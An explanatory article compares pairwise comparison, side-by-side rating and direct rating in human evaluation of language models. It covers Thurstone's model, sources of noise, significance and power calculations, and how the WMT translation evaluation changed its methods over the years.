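# Pairwise comparison and direct rating in human evaluation of language models, and how many comparisons a significant result takes

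## How people are asked to judge language models

In human evaluation of language models, people read what a model writes and judge how good it is. A program can mark tasks that have an answer key, but developers and researchers rely on people to judge writing that has none, such as a clear explanation, a tactful letter or a short story. They can ask a person to pick the better of two answers (pairwise comparison) or to score a single answer (direct rating), and researchers disagree about which method gives more trustworthy results for the same money.

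### One prompt, two answers, three ways of asking

Suppose a user asks two models why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. Model A correctly replies in two sentences that cold makes the starch recrystallise, and suggests the freezer. Model B's reply is longer, friendlier and pleasant to read, but it wrongly attributes the staling to the dry air in the fridge and suggests a paper bag.

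In a direct rating, the annotator (the person who judges, whether a crowdworker, an expert or an ordinary user) scores one answer at a time on a fixed scale. On a Likert scale (a short scale of ordered steps, here from 1 to 7), answer A might get a 6, and answer B, read an hour later or by someone else, might get a 5. The comparison happens only afterwards, when an analyst subtracts one average score from another.

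In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. Only this choice is recorded, so a win looks the same whether the winning answer was superb or merely less bad than the other. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website also called LMArena or Arena. Visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, declare a tie, or say that neither is good enough. The site uses these votes to produce a public ranking.

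In a side-by-side rating, the annotator sees both answers together but scores each one or marks the errors in each. An annotator who let B's remark about dry air pass may question it after seeing that A's explanation contradicts it, and lower B's score to 3 while leaving A's at 6.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds of task on the same material. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two without marking anything. The same three people judged a given translation in all three tasks, so that a difference in the results would reflect the task rather than the judges.

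Most studies don't fit neatly into one method, and their labels can mislead. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had three annotators score 100 pieces of writing from 1 to 5. The paper calls this a pointwise evaluation, but the annotators saw the pieces in matched pairs, so it was a side-by-side rating. The researchers also ran a separate pairwise comparison on 30 pairs. Other studies collect ratings and preferences in the same session. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes an evaluation in which annotators scored each of two answers from 1 to 5, could label common failures, and then stated a preference on a five-step scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other.

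The usual summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins, and it depends on how the analyst treats ties. If a model has 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses, counting each tie as half a win, as the Cohere team did, gives a win rate of 55%. Dropping the ties and counting only decisive votes, those that name a winner, gives 56%. Dividing outright wins by all votes gives 45%, which makes the model look worse than its opponent even though it won more often than it lost.

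### A hidden scale, read with noise

The theory behind pairwise comparison dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. He supposed that each specimen has a typical position on a hidden scale of perceived quality, and that an observer's impression on any one occasion falls somewhat above or below it. The same observer can therefore judge the same pair differently on two occasions. A verdict of "A is better" shows only that the observer's impression of A was higher than that of B at that moment, not how much higher.

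Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, give the simplest version of the model in modern notation. Let q_A and q_B be the true positions of two answers. Each perception is the true position plus noise from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread σ. Then

P(A beats B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the √2 appears because the difference carries the noise of both perceptions. If the answers are equally good, A wins half the time. If A sits one σ higher, it wins about 76% of the time. Read backwards, the formula turns a win rate into a distance: a model that wins 55% of comparisons sits only about 0.18σ above its rival, so the gap is far smaller than the wobble in a single reading. The Bradley–Terry model, on which public rankings of language models rely, differs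 mainly in using a slightly different curve.

A single vote records which response an observer preferred, but not by how much. Impressions of 6.1 against 6.0 and of 6.1 against 2.0 produce the same vote. The size of the gap can be estimated only from how often repeated votes go each way, which requires some noise. When every observer picks A, the formula gives an infinite distance, and the votes alone set no upper limit on it. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore advise comparing things close enough in quality that observers sometimes confuse them.

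Direct ratings can show how much better one answer is than another, but each annotator has to decide what deserves a 5 and apply that rule consistently. An analyst who pools several annotators' scores also has to assume that their rules agree. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that the scale can shift between participants, and within one participant from day to day, even after careful training. They give an example from image quality research, where the makers of a well-known dataset collected scores in seven sessions, each limited to one kind of distortion, and then needed eight more experiments to put the scores on a common scale.

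Thurstone had already recognised why comparisons avoid part of this problem. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, so the generosity cancels out when the two are compared. He also described an opposing effect, contrast, in which a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone and so exaggerate the gap. For specimens as complex as handwriting, he thought it safe to ignore both effects. Language model answers are surely complex in that sense, but whether contrast stays small for them needs to be tested.

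His law also began with one observer judging the same pair many times. He wrote that extending it to a group, where each person judges a pair once, was an extra assumption, and that it was safe only if prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group. If half the annotators love B's friendly tone and half hate it, a 50% win rate would not reflect any annotator's preference.

### Where the noise comes from

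Noise here means any variation in judgements that does not come from a difference in quality. It has several sources, and fixing one does little to reduce the noise from another.

The prompts are a sample, and another equally reasonable set might have suited the other model better. Most models also produce a different answer each time they receive the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources of noise for automatic benchmarks, where a program marks the answers instead of a human judge. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models always repeated their answers exactly, a new sample of questions would typically move a score by about five, so a lead of two is too small to show which model is better. Across many pairs of models, Wang found that the randomness of the answers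 usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging over several answers to each question reduces the noise from random answers, but only more questions reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Human evaluation also has both sources of noise, though their proportions may differ.

Annotators also disagree with one another in pairwise comparisons. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six annotators judge the same 120 pairs of answers and excluded one who agreed less with the others. The remaining five reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement was much better when both people picked a winner. So a good part of the disagreement was about how large a difference has to be before it counts,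 a personal threshold similar to the one that makes direct ratings inconsistent.

Differences between annotators make results even less reliable when a few people each supply many judgements. A hundred votes from five people hold less information than a hundred votes from a hundred people, because each person's tastes affect all of their votes. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect in simulations based on real datasets of conversations labelled for safety and comments labelled for toxicity. On the toxicity data, finding a significant difference in accuracy between two simulated models took 500 labels when the analysis ignored who had given each label, but 2,500 when the simulation accounted for the same people labelling whole batches of comments. The factor of five may not apply to pairwise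 comparisons, since these labels were for single items, but repeat voters raise the same problem there.

The same person may judge a pair of answers differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged pairs after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 cases (68%), and in the rest they switched sides or found the two about the same. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Thurstone's model predicts that order, since noise can more easily reverse a small perceived gap.

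### What 55 wins in 100 can show

Because votes are this noisy, a model's lead may be due to luck. The standard check assumes that the two models are equally good, that nobody calls a tie, and that each vote is an independent toss of a fair coin. It then calculates how often the tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the actual votes.

If two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 55 wins in 100 would occur about 37% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 550 wins in 1,000 would occur less than 0.2% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the calculation assumes equality, along with every other assumption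 in the test. A very small p-value may therefore mean that one model is better, or that the votes were not independent, for example because ten people cast all 1,000 of them.

A confidence interval is more informative. It is roughly the range of true win rates consistent with the votes at the chosen confidence level. At 95%, the interval for 55 wins in 100 comparisons is about 45% to 65%, which includes a clear loss, a tie and a large win. For 550 wins in 1,000, it is about 52% to 58%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many studies would contain the true value.

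Power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists, and researchers can calculate it before anyone votes. Suppose the true win rate is 55%, a preference margin (the distance from 50%, written δ) of 0.05. With 100 votes, the better model needs at least 61 wins for a significant result on an exact test, and it gets that many only about 13% of the time. With 1,000 votes, the power is about 88%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

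Larger differences are easier to detect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) consider a case where 65% of people prefer one system. A sample of 100 people gives over 80% power to detect that preference, while a sample of 25 gives about 30%. With 25 people, a system needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for a significant result, so whenever a study this small detects the better system, it overstates the lead.

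Low power is also why "not significant" does not mean "equal". The 100-vote study would miss a real 55% winner most of the time, so a non-significant result from it is weak evidence that the models are equal. The same caution applies to the participants who changed their minds. With so few repeats, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 74% and 59% about one time in six. The gap is therefore not significant, but it would be rash to conclude that strong preferences are no steadier than weak ones.

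Anyone who wants to claim that two models are equally good has to test for it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence testing, in which the researcher first states the largest difference that would be too small to matter and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If a win rate between 45% and 55% counts as a practical draw, the researcher usually checks whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside those limits. With 51 wins in 100 comparisons, the interval runs from about 43% to 59% and the test is inconclusive, but with 510 wins in 1,000 it narrows to about 48% to 54%, and the researcher can call the result a draw.

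### Where the positions part

Some researchers would ask annotators only which of two answers is better, because comparing is simple and doesn't require each annotator to form their own scoring scale. Others would have annotators score each answer separately, because a score describes the answer itself rather than how it compares with another. A third group would show two answers together but collect a score or a list of errors for each, hoping to keep the detail of separate ratings while making the scores more consistent.

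Papers on pairwise comparison and direct rating disagree on how many judgements a significant result takes and which method gets more out of the same hours of human work. They also disagree on whether the two methods measure the same thing, or whether a model can win more comparisons yet receive lower ratings. A further disagreement is whether thousands of comparisons, made by different people on different prompts, can be combined into one ranking.

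## The case for asking which of two answers is better

Supporters of pairwise comparison argue that people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on a scale. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, use terms from psychology to say that absolute identification (naming the level of a single item) is less reliable than relative discrimination (saying which of two items has more of something). An annotator who sees both answers about stale bread on the screen does not have to remember what kind of answer they gave a 5 an hour ago. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, call a comparison "local" because the verdict has to make sense only for the pair in front of the annotator.

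Pairwise comparison also doesn't require annotators to share a scale. Suppose a strict annotator would give answers A and B a 4 and a 3, while a lenient one would give them a 7 and a 6. Both prefer A by one point, but if the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, B wins by two points. In a pairwise comparison, both would vote for A. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found that even professional translators who marked errors in the same texts often produced quite different spreads of scores, probably because they disagreed about which errors were minor and which were major.

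When most answers are good, most ratings also fall near the top of the scale, and two answers that both get a 5 can't be ranked even if one is better. Liang and colleagues studied 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2018. After each conversation, the user rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again, and 44% of the conversations got a 5. An expert rated 50 of those conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. The Alexa team had also noticed in its own user studies that people who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

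Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of the Gunrock conversations. They agreed closely with each other (0.83 on kappa, a measure of agreement like Krippendorff's alpha), but they disagreed with the users' ratings on roughly a third of the pairs. They disagreed on 45% of the pairs whose user ratings were one point apart, which is little better than chance, and on 16% of those whose ratings were four points apart.

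These numbers make ratings look somewhat worse than they are. When someone else rates a conversation that already has a 5, the score can only stay the same or fall. The judges also changed along with the method, since the researchers were trained and read transcripts, whereas the users were untrained and had taken part in the conversations. A user who rates a clumsy conversation highly because they enjoyed it and would want another is not making a mistake. Liang and colleagues accept that many noisy ratings can show which of two systems is better, but they argue that such ratings cannot reliably identify individual bad conversations.

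### The same texts, rated and compared

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, compared the two methods on the same texts. The texts came from programs that chose how to refer to people in Wikipedia articles, wrote wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, or described pictures of furniture and faces. One group of annotators rated each text on its own for clarity and fluency. Another group saw two texts at a time and moved a slider towards the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger. Within each group, every annotator saw the same number of texts from each program.

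| Task and quality | Trials (rating / comparison) | Agreement between annotators (rating / comparison) | Significant differences between systems (rating / comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 300 / 300 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 19 / 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 300 / 300 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 27 / 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 484 / 1,210 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 24 / 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts, fluency | 484 / 1,210 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 23 / 32 of 55 |
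| Pictures, clarity | 896 / 3,136 | 0.47 / 0.57 | 7 / 19 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | 896 / 3,136 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 15 / 22 of 28 |

Kendall's W measures agreement, meaning how similarly the annotators ranked the systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was higher for comparisons than for direct ratings in four of the six cases, and comparisons found more significant differences in five.

The picture descriptions show the effect of strict and lenient annotators especially clearly. Clarity ratings depended more on the annotator than on the system that wrote the description. When annotators compared descriptions instead, the system mattered far more, and differences between annotators were no longer significant. However, the ratings were given on a slider without numbers, which probably encouraged annotators to use the scale in their own ways.

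The counts of significant differences are weaker evidence than they look because the comparison version had 2.5 to 3.5 times as many trials, and so more power, in two of the three tasks. In the Wikipedia task, the only one with equal numbers of trials, comparisons did better on clarity and worse on fluency, for a total of 50 significant differences against 46 for ratings. Belz and Kow suggest that fluency may have suffered because annotators compared each system's text only with the original human text. Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred a text, so the experiment did not test a simple choice between two texts.

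### Comparing whole conversations

A chatbot that repeats itself may look fine in any single reply, so researchers who compared single replies missed faults like this. Those who asked for a score after a whole conversation found that annotators used the scale inconsistently. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) proposed comparing whole conversations instead. An annotator reads two conversations side by side, focuses on one speaker in each, and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The annotator cannot choose a tie.

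Pairwise comparison makes it easier to check annotators' work. Each annotator's first pair contains a conversation between two people and one with a poor chatbot, and the researchers discard the work of anyone who prefers the chatbot. Such a check is harder to build for ratings, because nobody knows whether a conversation deserves exactly a 3. The researchers can also compare a new model's conversations with saved ones from an old model. With ratings, they would have to collect new scores for both, because the first systems that annotators see affect how they score the rest.

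Li and colleagues set their pairwise results against ratings from earlier papers. When chatbots discussed Wikipedia topics, comparisons showed significant differences in 8 of 10 pairings and ratings in 6. But when chatbots made small talk, ratings were better at detecting differences in how engaging they were, with significant results in 5 of 9 pairings against 3 for comparisons.

Comparisons detected all nine differences only when annotators read conversations that each chatbot had held with itself, which are cheaper to collect. But one chatbot won 55% of its comparisons against a simple baseline when both had talked to people, and only 26% when each had talked to itself, because its conversations with itself quickly broke down. The 26% result was statistically significant but gave the wrong answer about which chatbot people would prefer to talk to.

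The method caught on anyway, and *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used it as the main evaluation. Two of the method's inventors then joined Smith and colleagues in testing five evaluation methods, and they found that none was best overall. Comparing whole conversations tended to work best when differences between chatbots were subtle or showed only after several turns. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well for models that were alike except for a small difference in quality, such as a larger and a smaller version of the same design.

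### What judging on the same prompt gains

Pairwise comparison is appealing partly for statistical reasons. Some prompts are hard for every model, and if model A happens to get more of them than model B, its average score can be lower even if the two models are equally good. Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of error from the difference between their scores.

Let the scores of each model vary from prompt to prompt with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt. If the models answer different prompts, the variance of the difference between two scores is 2σ². If they answer the same prompts, it is

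Var(s_A − s_B) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

For example, two models might each receive 100 ratings, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 between their ratings on the same prompt. The standard error of the difference between their averages (its typical error from chance) is 0.14 points if the models answer different prompts and 0.10 if they answer the same ones. A lead of 0.25 points is then 1.8 standard errors in the unpaired study and 2.5 in the paired one. A significant result requires about 2, so the difference is significant only in the paired study. Without pairing, each model would need 200 ratings to match that precision.

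Miller (2024) derives the same result for benchmark scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and calls the gain "free" because it needs no extra data. (His worked example gives a reduction of a third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half.) Wang also recommends paired analysis as a general rule.

The gain from pairing varies a great deal for human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured it on six sets of human scores for machine translations in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. Using different source texts for the two systems increased the variance by 128% to 181% in the three datasets where annotators had marked individual errors, but by only 16% and 18% in two where they had placed each translation on a scale. By the formula above, 181% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 and 16% to one of about 0.14. Pairing therefore helped least with plain direct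 ratings, perhaps because noise from the annotators obscured the difficulty that the translations shared.

### Researchers can pair ratings too

With direct ratings, too, subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels out the difficulty of the prompt and the annotator's general leniency, provided the same person rates both models' answers to the same prompts. The strict annotator's scores of 4 and 3 and the lenient annotator's 7 and 6 both give A a lead of one point.

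Riley and colleagues tested this arrangement by drawing simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, who had seen one translation at a time. They measured how often a repeat of a study would keep all the significant differences between systems in the same direction. For English to German, giving all the translations of a text to the same person roughly doubled that probability compared with assigning them at random. Adjusting each person's scores to the same average and spread also helped, especially when different people had rated the competing translations. Carefully planned direct ratings can therefore provide much of the benefit that supporters claim for comparisons.

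Pairing does not solve the ceiling problem, however. If an annotator gives both bread answers a 7, the difference is zero, and no later adjustment can recover a preference the annotator could not express. A longer scale would help, but annotators would then have to make finer absolute judgements, which people find hard. Pairing also does not stop an annotator's standards from drifting between the two answers. The case for comparisons is therefore strongest when the models are close, most answers are good and the annotator can see a difference. If the annotator can't see one, a comparison ends in a tie or a guess and does no better than two equal ratings.

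### Rankings checked against known answers

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested the common worry that comparisons reward answers that merely look good. They used five benchmarks with known answers, such as school mathematics and graduate-level science. On each, they ranked between 10 and 27 models by accuracy and by pairwise comparisons in which the judge did not see the correct answer. On four benchmarks, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. On the fifth, SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, they ordered 20% differently.

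All the judges were AI models, so the study only indirectly supports having people compare answers. Remeli and Hardt also asked the judges which answer they were more confident was correct, a narrower question than which answer a user would prefer. They leave open whether the result extends to tasks without a known answer, which are where developers most need human judgement.

Comparing answers worked better than grading them separately when the judge was weak. The model that judged SimpleQA could answer only 4.9% of the questions correctly itself. When it graded each answer separately as right or wrong, the resulting ranking put 38% of the pairs in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as when it compared answers. With a much stronger judge, the two methods worked about equally well. If people behave the same way, comparisons would help most when annotators know too little to grade an answer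 by itself. That is plausible for a crowdworker reading an expert-level answer, but it needs a test with human judges.

### Where blind comparisons are in use

In a blind comparison, the judge does not know which model wrote which answer. Developers now run such comparisons on their own users. Between 1 and 14 November 2025, xAI gradually released early versions of its chatbot model Grok 4.1 without announcing them, and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. Users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time, which is a clear lead, although its exact meaning depends on how xAI counted ties.

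xAI also advertised first place on Chatbot Arena, which by 2025 had collected millions of human comparisons, according to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. The company called its 31-point lead over the best rival from another developer "commanding". On the site's scale, a lead of that size corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

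Smaller projects have also adopted crowd voting. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, had voters judge which writing was cleaner and turned the votes into ratings for 18 models. The 90% interval for one model's rating ran from 1424 to 1577, about five times the lead xAI advertised. The researchers concluded that the ratings were too imprecise to show whether voters agreed with the benchmark's automatic measures.

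## The case for scoring each answer on its own

A pairwise vote does not record whether either answer was good, so a model can win most of its comparisons and still be unfit for use if its rivals are worse. Supporters of direct rating therefore want a score for each answer. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) distinguish choosing the best model from characterising how good it is. They argue that most evaluation methods do the first, but that finding a model's serious faults requires the second.

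### Scores and standards

People deciding whether a model is ready for use usually have a standard in mind, and a rating scale can refer to it. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) defines the steps of a 0-to-100 scale for translations partly by how much work a translation still needs. A translation that scores 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, one between 65 and 80 needs light proofreading, and one between 45 and 60 needs substantial revision. At 20 or below, the text needs a new translation. A publisher who can pay only for light proofreading can count how many of a model's translations score at least 65, which can't be worked out from a 60% win rate against another model.

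Supporters of pairwise comparison can partly answer this objection. Voters on Chatbot Arena can say that neither answer is good enough, which separates two bad answers from two good ones. Researchers can also compare each model with a human answer of known quality, so that its win rate is measured against a fixed standard. But that answer marks only one level of quality, and once every model beats it nearly every time, it no longer helps measure them.

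### Counting models or counting pairs

Direct rating also appears to need fewer judgements when there are many models. A set of m models contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. With 100 judgements per model or per pair, rating 50 models takes 5,000 ratings, while comparing every pair takes 122,500 votes. Adding a 51st model takes 100 more ratings, or 5,000 more votes if it is compared with every other model.

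The number of pairs is a weak argument against pairwise comparison, though, because nobody has to compare them all. Doing so would put each of the 50 models in 4,900 votes, far more than the 100 ratings it would otherwise get, which is a good reason to compare only some of the pairs. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) cites a 2017 result by Maystre and Grossglauser that a good ranking of m models needs a number of comparisons proportional to m log m, which grows only a little faster than the number of models. Annotators can also rank several answers at once, and a ranking of five answers settles 10 pairs.

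### How WMT changed its mind

Machine translation researchers have tried both methods on a large scale at WMT, a yearly evaluation. In 2006 and 2007, its first two years, annotators scored each translation for adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps) and fluency. According to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), WMT switched to ranking in 2008 because ranking took less effort and annotators agreed more often. By 2016, annotators were ranking five translations at a time. WMT treated each ranking as 10 pairwise comparisons and used TrueSkill, a rating system for games, to turn the results into scores.

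Ranking translation systems gave their order but not the size of the gaps between them. In 2016 WMT tried direct assessment (DA), in which an annotator rates one translation at a time from 0 to 100. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016), a talk at that year's conference, sets out the organisers' reasons for considering using only DA. The two methods ordered the systems almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 across seven language pairs. Ranking had taken about eight hours of work per system, whereas 500 direct ratings would take about two and a half. Crowdworkers could also do all the rating of translations into English, because they compared the meaning with a human translation and so didn't need to know the source language.

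Direct assessment (DA) found almost as many significant differences as ranking did, but the two methods' judgement counts were hard to compare. When several systems produced the same translation, the ranking task showed it once and credited the result to all of them, while the DA trial did not. This put DA at a disadvantage, and Graham called it "really an unfair comparison". WMT made DA its official method in 2017.

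The next problem was who did the rating. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had translations from the 2020 evaluation judged again in three ways. One group of crowdworkers and one of professional translators scored them from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark every error they find, up to five per passage, and label its type and severity. The ten translations in each language pair included some by humans, which should have scored well.

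| Method | Annotators | Ranks of the three human translations, English to German | Ranks of the two human translations, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT score, 0 to 100 | Researchers and translators (German), crowdworkers (Chinese) | 1, 4, 10 | 9 of 9 (one not scored) |
| Plain score, 0 to 6 | Crowdworkers | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Plain score, 0 to 6 | Professional translators | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
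| MQM | Professional translators | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

The official scores put a human translation last in both language pairs, below every machine system. Freitag and colleagues concluded that evaluators should mark errors explicitly, but their table also gives some support to plain scores. Professionals who chose a number from 0 to 6 also put every human translation first. Who did the rating therefore seems to have mattered more than whether they gave scores or marked errors, although the professionals also supplied three ratings per passage and the official evaluation fewer than one. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) had already warned that the studies in favour of crowdworkers used older, weaker systems and might not apply to better ones.

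MQM adds detail that a plain score lacks. A formula calculates the overall score from the errors annotators mark, adding 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and telling systems apart. One mistranslation that changes the meaning therefore adds as many points as five awkward phrases, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate the scores with other weights.

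For Chinese to English, the machine translations lost more points than the human ones to major errors, between 4.3 and 5.1 per passage compared with about 2.8. Both lost about as many points to minor errors, 0.74 and 0.82 for the two human translations and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the machine translations. A developer who saw only that people preferred the human translations would not know whether to work on style or on meaning.

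From 2021, WMT used MQM in its separate competition for automatic metrics, which need a reliable human standard to match. The main translation task kept the 0-to-100 scale, and in 2022 the organisers improved agreement by adding descriptions of what the levels mean. Cost was one of the main reasons the translation task did not use MQM. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM judgement can cost about ten times as much as a plain score, because trained experts are expensive and classifying errors is slow. For some languages, no such experts are available.

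Error span annotation (ESA) was their compromise. Annotators mark errors as major or minor without naming the type, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. This score also avoids a problem with adding up penalties, which is that a text twice as long gets about twice as many. The researchers tested ESA on 12 systems and one human translation from WMT's 2023 English-to-German task, using WMT's MQM results as the standard. ESA and a new round of MQM each put 74 of the 78 pairs in the same order as the standard, while plain scores did clearly worse. WMT adopted ESA in 2024.

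A year later, WMT still used ESA for most languages and MQM for two language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that annotators judged each passage exactly twice. For most passages, at least one system's translation scored 90 or more, yet even the best system for a language often fell short of 90. Supporters of scores have this kind of result in mind, since win rates would show which system was best but not that it still had plenty of room to improve.

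In 2026 the organisers changed the task again. WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every system, where it had previously used automatic metrics to choose which ones they judged, and to show annotators competing translations together. To keep this affordable, it planned to sample weaker systems less often as the evaluation went on. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) lists the forthcoming results under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

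In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar and colleagues, several of them WMT organisers, had explained the change by arguing that judging translations in isolation is noisy and expensive. In their test, showing three translations at once cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. WMT's annotators now see translations together but still give each one its own absolute score from 0 to 100.

Evaluators can no longer pick the right rating method by checking which one ranks human translations first. In 2021 it was reasonable to distrust ratings that put a professional's translation last, but a low rank for a human translation may now be correct. By 2025, human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs at WMT, and *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy. It also found that different rating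 methods ranked the systems inconsistently.

### Finer scales and steadier rankings

Some complaints about ratings may really be about short scales. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had crowdworkers judge replies from three chatbots in 50 Reddit conversations. Four groups of 40 workers each used a different method. One group used a Likert scale from 1 to 6, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two used a continuous scale, giving each reply a number relative to the value of a human reply. That value was always 100 for one group, while a program calculated it for the other.

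| Method | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale, 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 33 |
| Ranking, best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 32.5 |
| Continuous, human reply worth 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 42.8 |
| Continuous, value set by a program | 0.83 | 0.81 | 43 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more consistent than Likert scales or ranking. They measure consistency by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all workers rate the replies in the same pattern. The conclusion clearly holds for the continuous scale with a fixed 100, but the other continuous scale was slightly less consistent than the Likert scale on coherence. Both continuous scales took about 30% longer.

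The study is also doubtful evidence for scoring answers in isolation, because workers using the continuous scales had a human reply to compare against. That shared reference may have produced some of the agreement. When the human reply was fixed at 100, readability and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 on the Likert scale, so workers may have based both scores on one general impression. Santhanam and Shaikh themselves suspect that workers stayed close to the reference number.

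Levtsov and Ustalov compared the stability of the two approaches without human judges, using existing models' outputs on two classification tasks and one text generation task. For the pairwise rankings, a program decided which of two outputs was closer to the correct answer, and a Bradley–Terry model combined the results. For the global scores, a standard metric such as accuracy gave each model one number. They found that global scores gave more reliable rankings and generally needed less data when the measure of quality was easy to define. Pairwise rankings needed many more comparisons when ties were common. On one classification task, 88% of comparisons were ties after each output was reduced to yes or no. Ties did less harm in text generation, where the pairwise ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score when half the results were ties.

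Levtsov and Ustalov also found that global scores can underrate a good model that makes rare but serious errors. When they added long random strings to 5% of a model's texts, the model fell to near the bottom on two of the three global metrics, while its pairwise rank hardly changed. They count this in favour of comparisons, but a user might disagree. Suppose model A scores 81 on 95 prompts and produces gibberish that scores 0 on the other five, while model B scores 80 on all 100. Model A wins 95% of the comparisons, but its average is about 77 and model B's is 80. For anyone who needs a model that never fails badly, the average is more useful than the win rate, and a count of the zeros is more useful still.

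It is unclear how far the stability results apply to people, because the raters in the experiments were programs. A program uses exactly the same scale for the first answer and the ten-thousandth, so the experiments don't test the main weakness of human ratings, which is that a person's scale can shift over time.

### When an 80 is not an 80

That weakness is serious for anyone comparing this year's scores with last year's, because a change of annotators can look like a change in translation quality. In their 2024 test of ESA, Kocmi and colleagues gave two groups of annotators the same translations and instructions. One group marked 0.45 errors per passage and the other 1.00. Two rounds of MQM differed even more, with 0.53 errors per passage in their own round and 3.37 in WMT's. The researchers attributed this mainly to the different annotators.

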